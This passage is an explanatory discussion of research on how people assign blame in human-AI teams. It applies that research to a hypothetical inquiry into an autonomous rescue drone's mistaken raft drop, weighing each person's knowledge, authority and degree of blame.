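The effect size *d* is the difference in units of the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. (For serious harm in the second study, a summary table in the paper gives 65.6, but the statistical test matches 64.6.)

In every comparison, people held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI. The effect was weakest in the first study, where participants with an AI teammate still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI. The researchers attribute the effect to people seeing an AI as less free to choose. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to justify the responsibility they had assigned.

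Nyilasy and colleagues also cite contrary evidence that people readily blame a machine after an error. It includes a study by Crolic and colleagues on customers' anger at chatbots and a review by Bonnefon and colleagues on people blaming AI more than humans for the same mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that this earlier work treated the person and the machine as separate, whereas people judging a team tend to ask which member was free to act differently. That explanation is plausible, but none of the four experiments compared the two situations directly.

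The bank experiments also differ from the drone's flight because participants imagined a mistake that the team made jointly, while the drone acted alone. The researchers say the effect might reverse if an AI had broad authority or the human had to follow a fixed procedure. They did not register their plans in advance, and nobody in the experiments faced a real penalty. The results are still a reason for an inquiry to establish what the operator saw, and when, before judging the operator's conduct.

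### Investigating the wasted raft

The rescue service's inquiry therefore has three failures that each score 1. It could add others, since a later time-out or a decision not to fly would also have prevented the drop. These equal scores don't distinguish between the people involved, so the inquiry has to find out what each of them knew and had the authority to do.

The most important fact is that the technician measured an average answer time of 10 minutes. At that average, the chance of no answer by minute 15 was e^(−15/10), or 22%, rather than the 5% on the signed sheet. For a flight with three questions, the highest figure rose from 13% to 45%. The rule for a lost link did not help because messages were still arriving late.

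| Person | What they knew before take-off | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | That an answer took about a minute to reach the drone, which was no longer true | Answer sooner, if they had known the real deadline |
| Technician | That the average answer time had doubled | Report it. The sheet gave them no power to stop the flight |
| Flight engineer | Whatever the technician passed on and their own check revealed | Stop the take-off if the relay had changed |
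| Planner | The answer times from the rehearsal | Require a timed test of the relay on the day |
| Authoriser | The signed figure of 5% | Cancel the flight, or forbid the drone to decide alone |
| Software engineer | How often the software mistakes engines for people | Improve the estimate, or warn the planner about it |

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame gives a rough measure of how much each person is to blame for the drone deciding this question alone. The authoriser, who believed the sheet, has a degree of blame of about 0.05 for approving the flight. The technician's would be about 0.22 for staying silent, provided that a warning would have stopped the flight. The operator's is close to 0 for waiting until minute 13, because the operator believed that a "no" sent then would arrive at minute 14.

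The operator should still explain why the answer took nine minutes. There may be a good reason, such as a blurred picture, which the stored image would confirm or rule out. But the service cannot fairly blame the operator for missing a deadline that its own screen displayed wrongly.

How much the technician is to blame depends on what happened to the measurement. If the service's rules required technicians to report a slow relay and the technician said nothing, the technician is the person most clearly to blame. If the technician told the flight engineer, who let the drone take off anyway, most of the blame moves to the flight engineer, who knew about the relay and could have stopped the takeoff. If the technician had nobody to tell, or didn't know that the answer time mattered, the people who designed the procedure bear more of the responsibility.

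Even a flight engineer who heard nothing may be like the doctor who did not check the patient's blood pressure. The sheet required the engineer to check that nobody had changed the relay, and an engineer who skipped this check should have known more than they did. But an engineer who did it properly could still have missed the fault, because the relay had slowed down without anyone changing it. The planner wrote the entry for this check and the authoriser is accountable for it, so both should explain why it did not include timing a message.

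The misread heat trace is weaker evidence against anyone. The software put the chance of a person at 58%, so about 42 in 100 such traces should turn out to be something else. The rule allowed a drop whenever the chance was above 33%, and the authoriser had approved it. One empty trace cannot show that the estimate was wrong. To test it, the inquiry would have to count how many people were found across many traces with similar scores.

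The authoriser is accountable for the flight in any case, but blame is harder to assign, because the authoriser did not know about the relay and might have approved a 22% chance anyway. Anything they said after the accident about whether they would have approved it would be poor evidence. The service should have written the highest acceptable figure on the sheet, so that a new measurement above it automatically cancelled the approval.

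The technician knew that the sheet was wrong but had no authority to stop the flight and prevent the drop. If the technician did not pass on the measurement, the authoriser, who had that authority, did not know about the error. The service can fix this before the next flight by requiring a timed relay test, sending the result to the authoriser, and letting whoever runs the test keep the drone on the ground until the authoriser replies.
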